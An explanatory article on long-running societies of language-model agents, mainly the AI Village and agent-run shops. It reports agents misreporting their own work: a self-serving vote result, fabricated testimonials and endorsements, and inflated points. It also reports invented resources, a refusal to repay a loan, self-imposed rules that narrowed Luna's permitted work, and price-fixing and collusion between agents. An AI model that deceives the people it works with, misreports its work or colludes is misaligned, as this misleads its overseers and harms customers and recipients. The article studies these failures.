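# Long-running societies of language model agents and the failures that emerge in them

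## What a long-running society of agents is and how it works

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it choose an action, see the result and choose again. Several agents form an agent society when they share an environment, can affect one another and stay there long enough to accumulate a history. Since 2025, researchers at companies, charities and elsewhere have run such societies for days, weeks or months and published records of what happened.

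*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests give one agent a bounded task and score it within minutes or hours. A business that uses agents for customer service or research may leave them running for months, alongside agents built by other firms. Some faults develop only after two weeks, or only when a second agent is present. Such a fault is an emergent pathology, which is a harmful or useless pattern that comes from interaction between agents or from accumulation over time, and that a brief test of one agent would not show.

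### The agent loop

The model retains nothing from one reply to the next. Any continuity comes from the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompt, tools, memory and schedule. The AI Village, where models from rival companies have shared a chat room since April 2025, has a fairly simple scaffold. Binksmith describes its cycle in *How the AI Village works*.

A turn begins when the scaffold assembles a prompt containing a description of the agent's situation and tools, the agent's memory notes, the latest chat messages, and the agent's recent actions with the reasoning behind them. The model writes its reasoning (the chain of thought) and then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as click at given coordinates, run a command or post a message. The model only writes the request. A server carries it out, takes a screenshot and builds the next prompt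 around the result. About every forty actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to note down whatever it should remember. The new note is added to the end of the existing memory, the rest of the recent material drops out of the prompt, and a new session begins. The server keeps the transcript, which is the complete record of inputs, reasoning, actions and results. An agent can query the transcript through a search tool, but it must first realise that something is missing.

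The model receives everything as text in a prompt, including a colleague's message, a web page and the agent's own note from last month. The wording alone does not show which of these anyone has checked.

### Memory, and how an error outlives its evidence

A prompt cannot grow beyond the model's context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, has a window of a million tokens, according to The AI Corner's *Everything You Need to Know to Master Claude's Fable 5*, but a run of days outgrows even that. If each action adds a thousand tokens of reasoning, results and chat (a round figure for illustration), the window is full after a thousand actions. In one of the five simulated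 towns of Emergence World, which ran for fifteen days, two agents took 8,168 actions between them, enough at that rate for each to fill the window four times. The model's recall also suffers well before the window is full. Engineers at Anthropic call the decline in accuracy as tokens accumulate "context rot", and they report it in every model, though it is gentler in some.

So the scaffold has to discard things. It can replace the window's contents with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction, or delete old tool results that the agent could fetch again. It can also let the agent write notes to a store outside the window, although the notes eventually need cutting too. When a Village agent's memory passes a set length, the scaffold prompts the agent to shorten it and rejects any version under 7,500 characters. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) recounts how an agent discovered this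 minimum by experiment.

*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) formalizes the limit on what an agent's compressed memory can hold. Let *s* be the true state of the task, *h* the full history of what the agent saw and did, and *m* the memory that replaces *h*. With the full history, the agent could estimate P(*s* | *h*), but after compression it can only estimate P(*s* | *m*). Since *m* comes from *h* alone, the three form a chain, *s* → *h* → *m*, and *m* cannot hold more information about *s* than *h* did. A summary can therefore lose evidence but cannot add any. It can also present a doubtful claim as certain, which makes the agent more confident than its history warrants.

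In an invented example, two agents, A and B, are organising a public lecture. A looks at a village hall's online calendar, finds the 14th blank, emails the hall and gets no answer. Its note at the end of the session reads "Hall looks free on the 14th, waiting to hear." A week later, A's memory has grown too long and is shortened, and the note becomes "Venue: village hall, 14th." When B asks in the chat where the lecture will be, A consults its memory and names the hall. B orders the posters and writes in its own memory that A confirmed the venue. If A later asks B to check, B will find that confirmation in its memory. The only evidence was the blank calendar, which is recorded in a transcript that neither agent opens.

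A system is more likely to lose the doubt attached to a claim when it has to compress its notes heavily. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote sixty claims that each carried a mark of doubt, mixed them with filler notes and had models compress them. With 25 words allowed for eight notes, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 21% of cases when it appeared in brackets after the claim, stored the claim as bare fact in 28%, and dropped the claim in the rest. When Kwon moved the doubt into a labelled field for certainty, the model preserved it in 44% of cases and stored the claim as bare fact in 11%. In an earlier sweep with looser limits, the strongest model preserved every mark of doubt in either format. Long runs tend to increase the risk because they leave an agent with a lot to remember and little room to store it.

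*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examines what an agent does with such a "fact". An agent had to rule on access requests from a user, Alice, whom its memory wrongly described as an administrator. When the description was unqualified, all five models tested wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it included the word "probably", two Claude models granted none, and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Kwon also tested two commercial memory tools, mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from conversation. Each rewrote a tentative remark about Alice's promotion as settled fact in all ten trials, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

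An agent's memory can also be wrong without anyone planting an error. In another of Kwon's set-ups, Alice had once been an administrator but had lost the role. Both memory tools updated their record if this news came up in the same session. If it came up in a session that never reached them, they kept the old fact, and the agent granted 69% of requests with one tool and 75% with the other. Letting the agent check its memory against a staff directory brought wrongful grants to zero in the three models Kwon tested this way. The scenarios were few and hand-built, and the agent usually had only its memory to go on, so the percentages would not carry over to a working office, though the mechanism probably would. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a memory with a wrong answer and no source is worse than an empty one, because a model with nothing to go on may decline to answer.

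Kozobarich, an outside observer of the AI Village, reports the same thing in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Within a session, agents often caught a false memory by going back to their action logs. After enough summaries, only the conclusion was left, and agents took it as given in the next session. Agents may also fail to act on correct notes. AI Digest reports that one Village agent concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" after it sent a colleague the same feedback twice, even though its memory held a rule to look for duplicates first.

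### Smallville and Project Sid

The idea of a town full of language models is older than the long runs. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents into Smallville, a cartoon village in the manner of the computer game *The Sims*. Each agent began with a paragraph of biography and ran on a version of ChatGPT. The scaffold did not summarise the past away. It kept every observation in a "memory stream" and, at each decision, gave every entry a score:

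score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term ran from 0 to 1. Recency decayed with the hours since the entry was last retrieved, the model rated importance, and relevance measured how close the entry was in meaning to the current situation. The highest-scoring entries went into the prompt. The agent also wrote "reflections" two or three times a day. These were general conclusions from recent entries, which the agent added to the stream and could draw on in later reflections.

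Park and colleagues gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and another the intention to run for mayor, then ran the village for two game days. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew of the party, eight knew of the candidate, and five of the twelve guests had attended the party. The run also showed small versions of the memory failures that later studies describe. One agent, Tom, recalled that he meant to discuss the election at the party but was not sure that there was a party, because the scaffold had retrieved one memory and missed the other. Isabella, the hostess, accepted nearly every suggestion her neighbours made, and eventually said she was interested in English literature because of their suggestions.

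In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera placed groups of up to about a thousand agents in the building game Minecraft. Each agent ran separate modules for speech, planning, memory and movement at the same time. In 20-minute runs, groups of thirty agents with identical personalities and a shared goal took on different roles, such as farmer, guard and miner. In another 20-minute experiment, 25 agents had to pay tax into a common chest. They paid about 20% of their goods, as the law required, then 9% after three agents campaigned against the tax and the voters cut it. When Altera kept the law fixed, payments did not change, which is decent evidence that the agents were following the law and not just the prevailing opinion. The evidence from a religious experiment is weaker. Twenty "priests" of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, preached in a world of 500 agents. Altera counted any agent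 that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert, so the count could include agents that mentioned the religion only to question it.

Neither project ran long enough to show what happens over weeks. Smallville's two game days allowed perhaps half a dozen rounds of reflection, and Park and colleagues called the timescale short and asked for longer observation. Altera's longest runs lasted about four hours, and the number of Pastafarians was still rising after two hours, so nobody knows where it would have levelled off. Both worlds were also closed to outsiders, who could not answer an email or complain. All the agents in each world ran on models from a single company.

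Some later work simulated more agents. *Agent Societies & Simulation*, an unsigned survey page, lists a 2024 simulation with a million. The projects relevant here instead ran for longer, over real days or months. They mixed models from several companies in one population and connected the agents to live news, email or working computers, where mistakes had consequences. Cost had been an obstacle. Two days of Smallville cost thousands of dollars in model fees, whereas Binksmith says the AI Village, which runs more than fifteen agents for four hours each weekday, costs around $10,000 a month.

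### Why fifteen days and nine months are hard to compare

Studies report the length of a run, or its horizon, in at least four units. Calendar days include the nights and weekends when nothing runs, while active hours include only the time when the agents are working. Simulated days follow a game's clock, and each action is one turn of the loop.

Of these, simulated days vary the most in real length. A simulated day lasted 20 minutes in Project Sid, so 12 of them passed in four hours. Simulating two days in Smallville took several real days. Emergence World runs on New York time, so its simulated days are as long as real ones.

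| Run | Calendar time | Active hours | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | several days | not reported | 2 days |
| Project Sid, longest runs | about 4 hours | about 4 | 12 days |
| Emergence World | 15 days | at most 360 | 15 days |
| AI Village, April to December 2025 | about 9 months | roughly 620 to 650 | none |

The active hours in the last row of the table are an estimate. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers nine months of the project, but the agents worked only on weekdays, for two hours a day at first and four to five by the end. The hours that AI Digest lists for each goal add up to about 490 by mid-November, and I estimated the rest by assuming the later pace continued. Nine months is eighteen times as long as fifteen days by the calendar, but less than twice as long in active hours.

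Agents in the same run also act at different rates. In one Emergence World town, two Claude agents took 8,168 actions, while three agents on xAI's model Grok took 2,277. Most of that town's agents died under the simulation's rules before the run ended, which explains some of the gap.

The right unit for measuring the length of a run depends on the fault. Memory errors build up each time an agent rewrites its memory, so they grow with the amount of activity. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a week's history of 350 turns is summarized at least three times, and calls the steady loss of rare details "summarization drift." Problems such as unanswered emails and outdated prices develop with calendar time instead, even while the agents are off.

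### Names for what goes wrong

Drift is gradual change in what an agent believes or does, with no single step that looks like a decision. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's mild preference that grows stronger each time the agent rewrites its memory, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. Goal drift is movement away from an assigned goal. For example, an agent assigned to answer complaints might spend a little more of each day sorting them, until it does nothing else. Akkil and colleagues use "normative drift" for cases where the behaviour of surrounding agents changes how well an agent follows rules.

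A loop is an action or exchange that repeats without progress. For example, an agent misses a button by a few pixels, assumes the page is slow when nothing happens, and clicks the same spot for an hour.

In a false-belief cascade, one agent's invented or mistaken claim spreads to others, who act on it. Altera's report on Project Sid describes a minimal case with two agents, in which Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's speech module outputs "Sure thing!" while her movement module sends her off exploring. Bob acts on her answer and goes to mine without a pickaxe.

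Escalation is a rise in the severity or frequency of harmful acts as agents respond to one another. Suppose one agent edits another agent's file without asking. The second agent reverses the edit and locks the folder, and the first agent then deletes the folder.

Agents collude when they cooperate against the interests of the people they serve or against the rules they are meant to follow. For example, an agent that reviews code might approve a colleague's untested work and get the same favour in return. To anyone watching the chat, this would look like ordinary cooperation.

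One incident can fall under several of these names. The village hall booking was drift while it stayed in agent A's memory, and it became a cascade when agent B ordered the posters.

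## The AI Village: frontier models sharing a chat room since April 2025

AI Digest, an initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, runs the AI Village. It began on 1 April 2025 with four agents that worked for two hours each weekday to raise money for charity. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and an email account, and the agents share a group chat. In principle, they can do anything a person could do on a computer. When a goal ends, the organisers post a new one and the agents keep their memories, so an agent may enter a chess tournament with notes from a fundraiser still in its prompt.

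Tekofsky counts seven agents running for three hours a day in the summer of 2025 and ten running for four to five hours by the end of the year. By August 2026 the main Village had 27 agents on 27 models, active for eight hours a day, and eleven more worked in a side Village open to humans. The organisers add new frontier models as companies release them and seldom remove old ones. AI Digest lists about sixty agents that have taken part. Its *Claude Opus 4.5* includes a memory note from 4 December 2026, so the Village is still running. Most goals last between one and four weeks. In the longest goal period, from 6 July to 6 November 2026, each agent had its own goal.

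In the first months, any viewer could write in the chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent agents on errands and sometimes played tricks on them. The organisers closed the chat to viewers once newer models could manage without this help. Tekofsky says the chat closed midway through a contest that began in late June 2025, whereas Binksmith, in the AI Village FAQ, says viewers could write until August. The agents have never been isolated, since they read the web and receive email, and the organisers still post one to four steering messages in a typical week.

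A Claude model writes AI Digest's summaries of each goal and each agent, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes. Figures that come only from these summaries are less reliable than those in the organisers' own articles.

### The contact list that did not exist

In May 2025 the organisers asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 told the others about a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and soon every agent was referring to the list and acting on it. Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours to this, which was most of a working week at two hours a day.

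The list probably began as a placeholder. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025) describes how o3, starting from a blank memory, got stuck while opening a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. When the agent later compresses its notes, it can drop the warning that the account is invented, as happened with the doubt about the village hall. The organisers compared the models and found that only o3 invented placeholders often. It also claimed to have a phone that the team could use to call venues.

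It mattered that o3 had put itself in charge. During the same project, viewers urged the agents to vote on who should lead, and o3 reported a result in its own favour without looking at the votes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted them and found nine of thirteen against o3, which then gave up the position. The claim about the contact list lasted longer, perhaps because the agents had nothing to count and could always suppose that the missing document was in another folder.

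Kozobarich describes an incident in which the agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans stepped in to tell them that it did not exist, the agents rejected the correction as gaslighting, because their logs were full of discussion of the document, though this was evidence only that they had searched for it. An agent later wrote in a history of the Village that its colleagues "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements." The organisers eventually retired o3, after months of similar inventions.

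### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile computer

In the summer of 2025 the agents competed to run the most profitable merchandise shop. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a single product, mainly because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded each failure in its memory as a system error. With a page of recorded bugs in its prompt, it treated the next misclick as another bug. It began to describe itself as trapped and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The organisers fixed its computer and talked to it until the distressed messages stopped.

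Tekofsky found that the other agents read Gemini's reports and began to doubt their own computers. In September 2025, they spent much of a week cataloguing bugs when they were supposed to be holding debates. According to AI Digest, they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported.

The belief returned in a stronger form in 2026. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" in which Gemini blamed a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". In one week of June, while the rest of the Village played text adventures, Gemini documented 58 supposed attacks. By then it treated even successes as evidence of the adversary. When a web search worked, it wrote that the enemy must be filtering by keyword and that its own precise wording had got past the filter.

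On 22 June the organisers asked all the other agents to help and gave them remote access to Gemini's screen. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes what followed. Several agents told Gemini that no adversary existed, but the more useful suggestion was to run two ordinary checks, fetching a web page from the command line and simulating a program's installation. Both worked. Claude Opus 4.6 also pointed out that the blocked connections on Gemini's firewall display were normal. Gemini formally withdrew its theory. By the organisers' count, it had taken nine minutes to change its mind. Fifteen agents had turned up to help, however, and later that afternoon several typed into the same terminal at once, garbling one another's commands.

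The correction was in Gemini's memory at the end of that day and a week later, though AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* says that the retraction "didn't hold for long". Gemini started accepting the Village's goals again but was no better at them, and it now attributed its misclicks to bugs instead of an enemy. In November 2026 it was still reporting that a website's search was "completely broken" before conceding that its own test was flawed. It also had a habit of posting hundreds of near-identical messages, including "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait", while it waited for something.

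Some of the technical problems were real, which makes the case harder to interpret. No one knows whether the model or that one agent's notes caused the behavior. Tekofsky asks whether a new Gemini with an empty memory would develop the same pattern. The 2026 relapse doesn't answer that question, because the agent that relapsed had inherited the notes from 2025.

### Spreadsheets in place of goals

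OpenAI's agents were the most likely to abandon the assigned goal. When the Village set out to complete as many games as possible in a week, o3 spent the time scrolling through its browser history looking for a spreadsheet. When the agents tested themselves on a benchmark they had designed, o3 took charge of the tracking document and logged everyone else's progress instead of doing the tasks. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* mentions a master spreadsheet of 856 rows. GPT-5 behaved similarly.

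The habit could draw in other agents. In November 2025 the goal was to start a blog and join the blogosphere, but the agents spent much of the last week of the month trying to repair an automated build for one of o3's code projects, left over from October. In January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader, the GPT agents formed an infrastructure team for the election.

Kozobarich offers an explanation that does not depend on any one company's models. An open-ended goal has no built-in measure of progress, so agents create their own signs of it, and documents are the easiest to produce. In August 2025 the organisers gave the agents a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks and invited ideas. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork large enough to see from a satellite, and Gemini scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents praised each other's ideas and kept adding to the plan. Within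 five minutes it included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and a schedule across 24 time zones, and o3 was drawing the flowchart. No single addition was foolish, since a scavenger hunt does need locations and a list of locations may well need a database.

Newer agents do more real work but still tend to measure it by quantity. Claude Sonnet 4.6's job was to build an animal welfare website, which had 122,729 pages by November 2026. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* says that the model, given a loop and a number, will run the loop "until the number is absurd". Claude Opus 4.8's goal was to help all the other agents reach theirs, but it ended up publishing poems for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was writing thousands. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the agent's own assessment: "So my proxy (poems shipped, flawlessly) never drifted; the goal did." This is a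 fairly pure case of goal drift, since every poem it published did help another agent.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

In October 2025 the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, sending one refusal to Opus 4.1 and another, from a different staff member, to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

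Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the page, and that this was "social proof". Kozobarich reports that the agents then wrote the supposed validation into memory as something to include in all future outreach. The claim grew in later emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, then Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it, and eventually Opus 4.1 wrote that the charity was "deploying globally". Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the refusal it received, and its memory contained both that refusal and Sonnet's claim, but the emails relied on the claim.

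The agents did much the same two weeks later, when no colleague had misled them. The earlier episode looks like a false-belief cascade, but it may have had another cause. This time the agents were promoting a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcasters. Most began accurately, but after five to ten emails they were inventing testimonials, player numbers and teachers who used the game in class. The only reasoning AI Village found before one set of numbers was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". An agent that rereads its last pitch while writing the next may be able to escalate its own claims without being misled by others.

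The four Claude agents tried to send about 300 of these emails in two weeks. They had made up most of the addresses too, so only a few dozen arrived. GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar inventions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones, but these samples are too small to show that either model differs from the Claudes. The organisers found no stated plan to deceive behind the emails, though their later review of 109,000 reasoning summaries found such plans in other cases. They told the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages, and later added a tool that agents must use to request approval before contacting a person. Binksmith says that agents had often overestimated how much their messages were worth to recipients, or had not considered it.

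### Shared misreadings in 2026

By 2026 the agents were better at checking facts, but a group of them could still talk itself out of a correct conclusion. In March the organisers had the agents build a role-playing game together. Each morning every agent rolled a virtual die, and any that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the code without the others noticing. Sonnet 4.5 gave itself away in a routine progress report. When Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet 4.5 denied it and said the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped log, but some agents could not find the message, doubt spread, and the agent that had first spotted the confession apologised for "amplifying unverified information." Kozobarich writes that in the same game DeepSeek-V3.2 read the untidy indentation in GPT-5's code as a coded message about eggs,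 and that the Village voted GPT-5 out.

In August 2026, agents shared a misreading that involved outsiders' assets. Opus 4.6 was trading on Manifold, a prediction market that uses a play currency called mana. It had taken out a loan and bet heavily on the tennis player Sinner after hallucinating that he had won two Grand Slam titles. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the viewer floomf2653, reconstructs the events from the public recordings. On 6 August, the day before the loan was due, Opus 4.6 was considering whether to sell at a loss. Then someone broke into its account and sent most of its mana away. The lender and other traders messaged Opus 4.6, asking it to repay.

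GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose goal was the wellbeing of AI systems, read these messages as a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and warned the chat. About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed an instruction in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure "from loan campaign". The next day it announced that it would not repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount.

Opus 4.5 had been relaying messages between Opus 4.6 and the traders. It had passed a demand for repayment to a trader called aydi, then told two other traders, but not aydi, that Opus 4.6 had declined. When it opened the conversation with aydi the next morning, it found only the demand, sent under its own name. The message did not fit the group's story of a pressure campaign, and Opus 4.5 concluded that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 recorded the supposed impersonation as another instance of the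 pattern.

floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's framing turned Opus 4.6 against repayment. The timing supports this, but Opus 4.6 also gave a simpler reason, which was that paying would "directly contradict my goal". It might have defaulted without any encouragement. The evidence for a shared misreading is stronger. The agents later described the mana that traders sent to Opus 4.6 as a spontaneous community rescue, and the Claude-written summary at AI Digest has the same version. floomf2653 points out that Manifold charges ten mana to send a message, and that the one large donor, who gave 5,000, had asked Opus 4.6 to put the money towards the loan.

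### Self-appointed leaders and self-imposed rules

DeepSeek-V3.2 gives orders more than any other agent, though nobody appointed it. By AI Digest's count, it directs other agents about one more time per hour than they direct it. The next highest agent, Opus 4.5, has a difference of 0.3 per hour. DeepSeek has this authority even though the organisers have caught it misleading other agents at a higher rate than any other model in the Village. Agents seem to agree readily to requests in general. When other agents asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to do something, it agreed 96% of the time, over 450 requests. They agreed to 97% of Gemini's own requests, even though it has perhaps the longest record of mistaken reports of any agent.

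Another case suggests how this happens. The organisers asked the agents to fine-tune a model to be their leader. GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification, and Claude Opus 4.7, then the most capable model in the Village, immediately agreed to it and expanded it. Opus 4.7's memory contained notes that favoured consensus and warned against distraction.

DeepSeek-V3.2's goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village, and it gave itself points for them. In September 2026 it reported making seven technical comments on other people's software projects. Opus 4.8 checked and found that none had posted, because the tool for running commands had failed without an error message. According to AI Digest, DeepSeek's score for itself fell from 98 to about 30. Another time, Sonnet 4.6 refused to help DeepSeek push Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept a made-up performance measure. Agents in 2025 had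 mostly gone along with such requests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models developed the opposite tendency. The organisers had restricted unsolicited contact with humans, and over the summer of 2026 these agents wrote themselves stricter rules than the organisers had set. GPT-5.6 Luna's goal was outreach to other AI agents, which needed no approval, but its memory filled up with notes about not messaging or bothering anyone. The restriction made sense for emailing strangers, but through these notes Luna gradually extended it to its own work. When an automatic prompt for idle agents kept going off, Luna replied that it was "applying an intentional consent-and-scope gate".

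Opus 4.6 built what it called a memory palace, a collection of 44,363 "rooms" that record events, conversations and thoughts about memory. Many of its memories are distorted and others are missing. Kozobarich finds that the agents generally write far more than they read, and that they produce onboarding guides without directing newcomers to them. Rewriting can also change a note's meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had noticed that agents on a social network were mostly talking to themselves, and it listed some threads to avoid. When it compressed its memory, the list became a warning that these threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation", according to Tekofsky in AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026).

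### What the agents achieved together

The first fundraiser brought in $1,984 for Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium. In June 2025, the agents also got 23 people to come to a park in San Francisco to hear their interactive story. Viewers in the chat helped with both. After the organisers closed the chat, the agents recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed without a control condition, and one of their blogs reached 98 subscribers in a week.

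In spring 2026 a more capable group of agents, with no humans in its chat, ran another fundraiser and raised $510. Tekofsky suggests that the audience had been the main source of donations in 2025, and that an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also promoted it mostly to other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The drop is therefore weak evidence about the models' ability, and better evidence of how much people contributed to the first result.

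Agents also helped one another when they were meant to compete. In the 2025 merchandise contest, agents from every company gave each other advice. When they competed to finish the most games, agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. The organisers repeated the games contest without a shared chat, and each agent stuck with the first game it found. This comparison is the clearest evidence from the Village that talking improved results.

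For a week in autumn 2025, the agents' goal was to give each other therapy. They wrote a handbook of "nudges", short messages telling a colleague to stop repeating an action or to check whether a bug was its own mistake. AI Digest credits the week with getting Gemini 2.5 Pro to go more than 175 minutes without posting needless updates. The effect seems to have worn off, given how Gemini behaved in 2026.

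The agents also split work. In early 2026, several of them together expanded an archive of the Village's history from 276 events to 487 in about two days, according to AI Digest. During the long goal of that summer and autumn, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote fiction and Opus 4.8 edited and published it. When Gemini's tools failed, Opus often read the chapters off Gemini's screen.

The agents improved most at correcting each other. From July to November 2026, Claude Opus 5 worked on disproving mathematical conjectures, mostly about graphs. It finished with 481 disproofs and 15 that it had withdrawn. Other agents reran its programs, and some read the code. GPT-6.1 Terra once showed that a check had skipped the smallest graphs, which included the only counterexample. Opus 5 noted that two agents who read its code had found two defects that four agents who ran it had missed. Mathematics suits this sort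 of review because a counterexample either works or does not, while there was no such test for the loan or the pressure campaign.

Agents can also introduce errors when they correct each other. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 said in the chat that it had answered a reader's comment. Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on its own blog, didn't find it and said that it did not exist. Opus 4.5 accepted this, replied to the comment a second time and published an essay about its supposed hallucination. A reader then pointed out that the first reply had been there all along.

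### Faults that newer models no longer show

Tekofsky reports that, as of early 2026, GPT-5.2 had not made up resources as o3 did, or drifted into working on spreadsheets. Gemini 3 Pro kept working after setbacks and didn't write despairing messages like Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Opus 4.5 worked at nearly double the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 15 chess matches compared to 8, and 18 digital museum exhibits compared to 8. In 2025, GPT-4o kept "falling asleep" and GPT-4.1 kept looping, but by May 2026 GPT-5.4 did neither. Early agents sometimes planned to attend events in person, as if they were human. Later ones were more likely to write that they were in a simulation or a test.

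New odd behaviors replaced some of the old ones. GPT-5.4 spent its time repeatedly searching the Village's history. Gemini 3 Pro met the goal of an empty inbox by archiving every email at once. During a chess game, it wrote as though its computer were being operated by a human who had become slow and needed coffee.

The gains came mostly from replacing models, and there is little sign that agents improve from spending a long time in the Village. By November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been active for 2,038 hours and was still blaming its tools. The scaffold may also account for part of the improvement. Binksmith says the organisers give Gemini agents an extra instruction to look up a button's exact coordinates before clicking, and the approval tool now catches the kind of email that caused trouble in 2025.

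### One instance, one memory and no control group

Tekofsky calls the Village's episodes existence proofs, meaning they show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it does. With rare exceptions, the Village runs one instance of each model, with one memory, so a trait of the model can't be distinguished from an accident of that agent's history. The organisers have not rerun the Village from the start to see whether another contact list appears. The models of early 2025 were also weak at using a screen and mouse, and an agent that misclicked for two weeks might have done well with direct access to the same services.

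Binksmith describes a partial check on whether the Village's own scaffold was holding the models back. The organisers added a second Opus 4.5, running in a scaffold based on Anthropic's Claude Code, and over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two. That makes it less likely that the Village's scaffold was limiting Opus 4.5, but the comparison does not address the other models, or traits that depend on what an agent has written in its notes.

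The organisers have also given some of the Village's goals to a single agent working alone. Tekofsky says the lone agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. There were only a few runs and the comparison was informal, but it fits the episodes, since the chat led agents to better choices in the games contest but every agent lost eight hours to it in the contact list episode. The strongest agents may lose the most from working in a group, because weaker agents' false reports take up their time too.

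## Agent-run shops: price agreements and overnight conversations

A shop's bank balance is a natural measure of its success, which few of the AI Village's goals had apart from the merchandise contest. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has put agents in charge of shops in simulation and in real offices. In its Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Rivals there sometimes fixed prices. In Project Vend, a joint experiment with Anthropic, an agent ran a real shop and later acquired a second agent as its manager, which approved most of what it was meant to check.

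### The rules of the Arena

The Arena is a competitive version of the single-agent test in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and pays $2 a day for the location. It looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries run late, and customers write to demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The prompt tells the agent to maximise profit and says that only its final bank balance counts.

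In the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade stock and send money, but each gets its own score. In the July 2026 round, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human names for them, so they could not tell which model ran which machine. They could also complain to the management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint got the same automatic reply, saying the complaint "may or may not be acted upon", and that no one ever intervened.

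### Two machines selling water

An invented example shows why such agents might agree on a price, and why the agreement might not last. A and B have machines side by side and sell the same bottled water, which costs them $1 a bottle. At $3, 40 people a day buy water, and at $2, 60 people do. Everyone uses the cheaper machine, and when the prices are equal the customers split evenly. The daily profits are:

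| | B charges $3 | B charges $2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $3** | A $40, B $40 | A $0, B $60 |
| **A charges $2** | A $60, B $0 | A $30, B $30 |

If both charge $2, each makes $30. If they agree on $3, each can make $40. But if B charges $3, A can drop to $2, take all 60 customers and make $60. If the machines were open for only one day, A and B would each do better at $2 whatever the other charged, so neither would have a reason to honour the agreement.

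Repeating the game changes this. Suppose B charges $3 until A undercuts it, and $2 every day after that. Compared with keeping the agreement, undercutting earns A $20 more on the first day and $10 less on each day after. Two days of the price war cancel the gain, and from the third day A is worse off. Let δ be the probability that the game continues for another day. Keeping the agreement is worth 40/(1 − δ) to A, and breaking it is worth 60 + 30δ/(1 − δ), so A does at least as well by keeping it when δ is 2/3 or more. Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If B takes a week to notice, A gains $140, and it takes two weeks of price war to cancel that out.

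The Arena also has a fixed end, which weakens the threat. On the last day there is no future profit to protect, so both agents should undercut each other. If both foresee this, they have nothing to protect on the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. People who play such games often cooperate anyway until the end is near.

An agent's incentive to cheat also depends on whether it aims for a high balance or for a higher balance than its rival's. A price war costs both sellers the same amount, so it doesn't reduce the $60 lead an agent gained on the day it cheated. Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance, but it also publishes who won, and TechRepublic describes the assignment as making more money than the other models. An agent that understood the assignment that way would have good reason to propose agreements and then break them.

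Under the agreement, 40 customers pay a dollar more and another 20 go without water. The sellers together gain $20 a day, and the customers lose at least $40.

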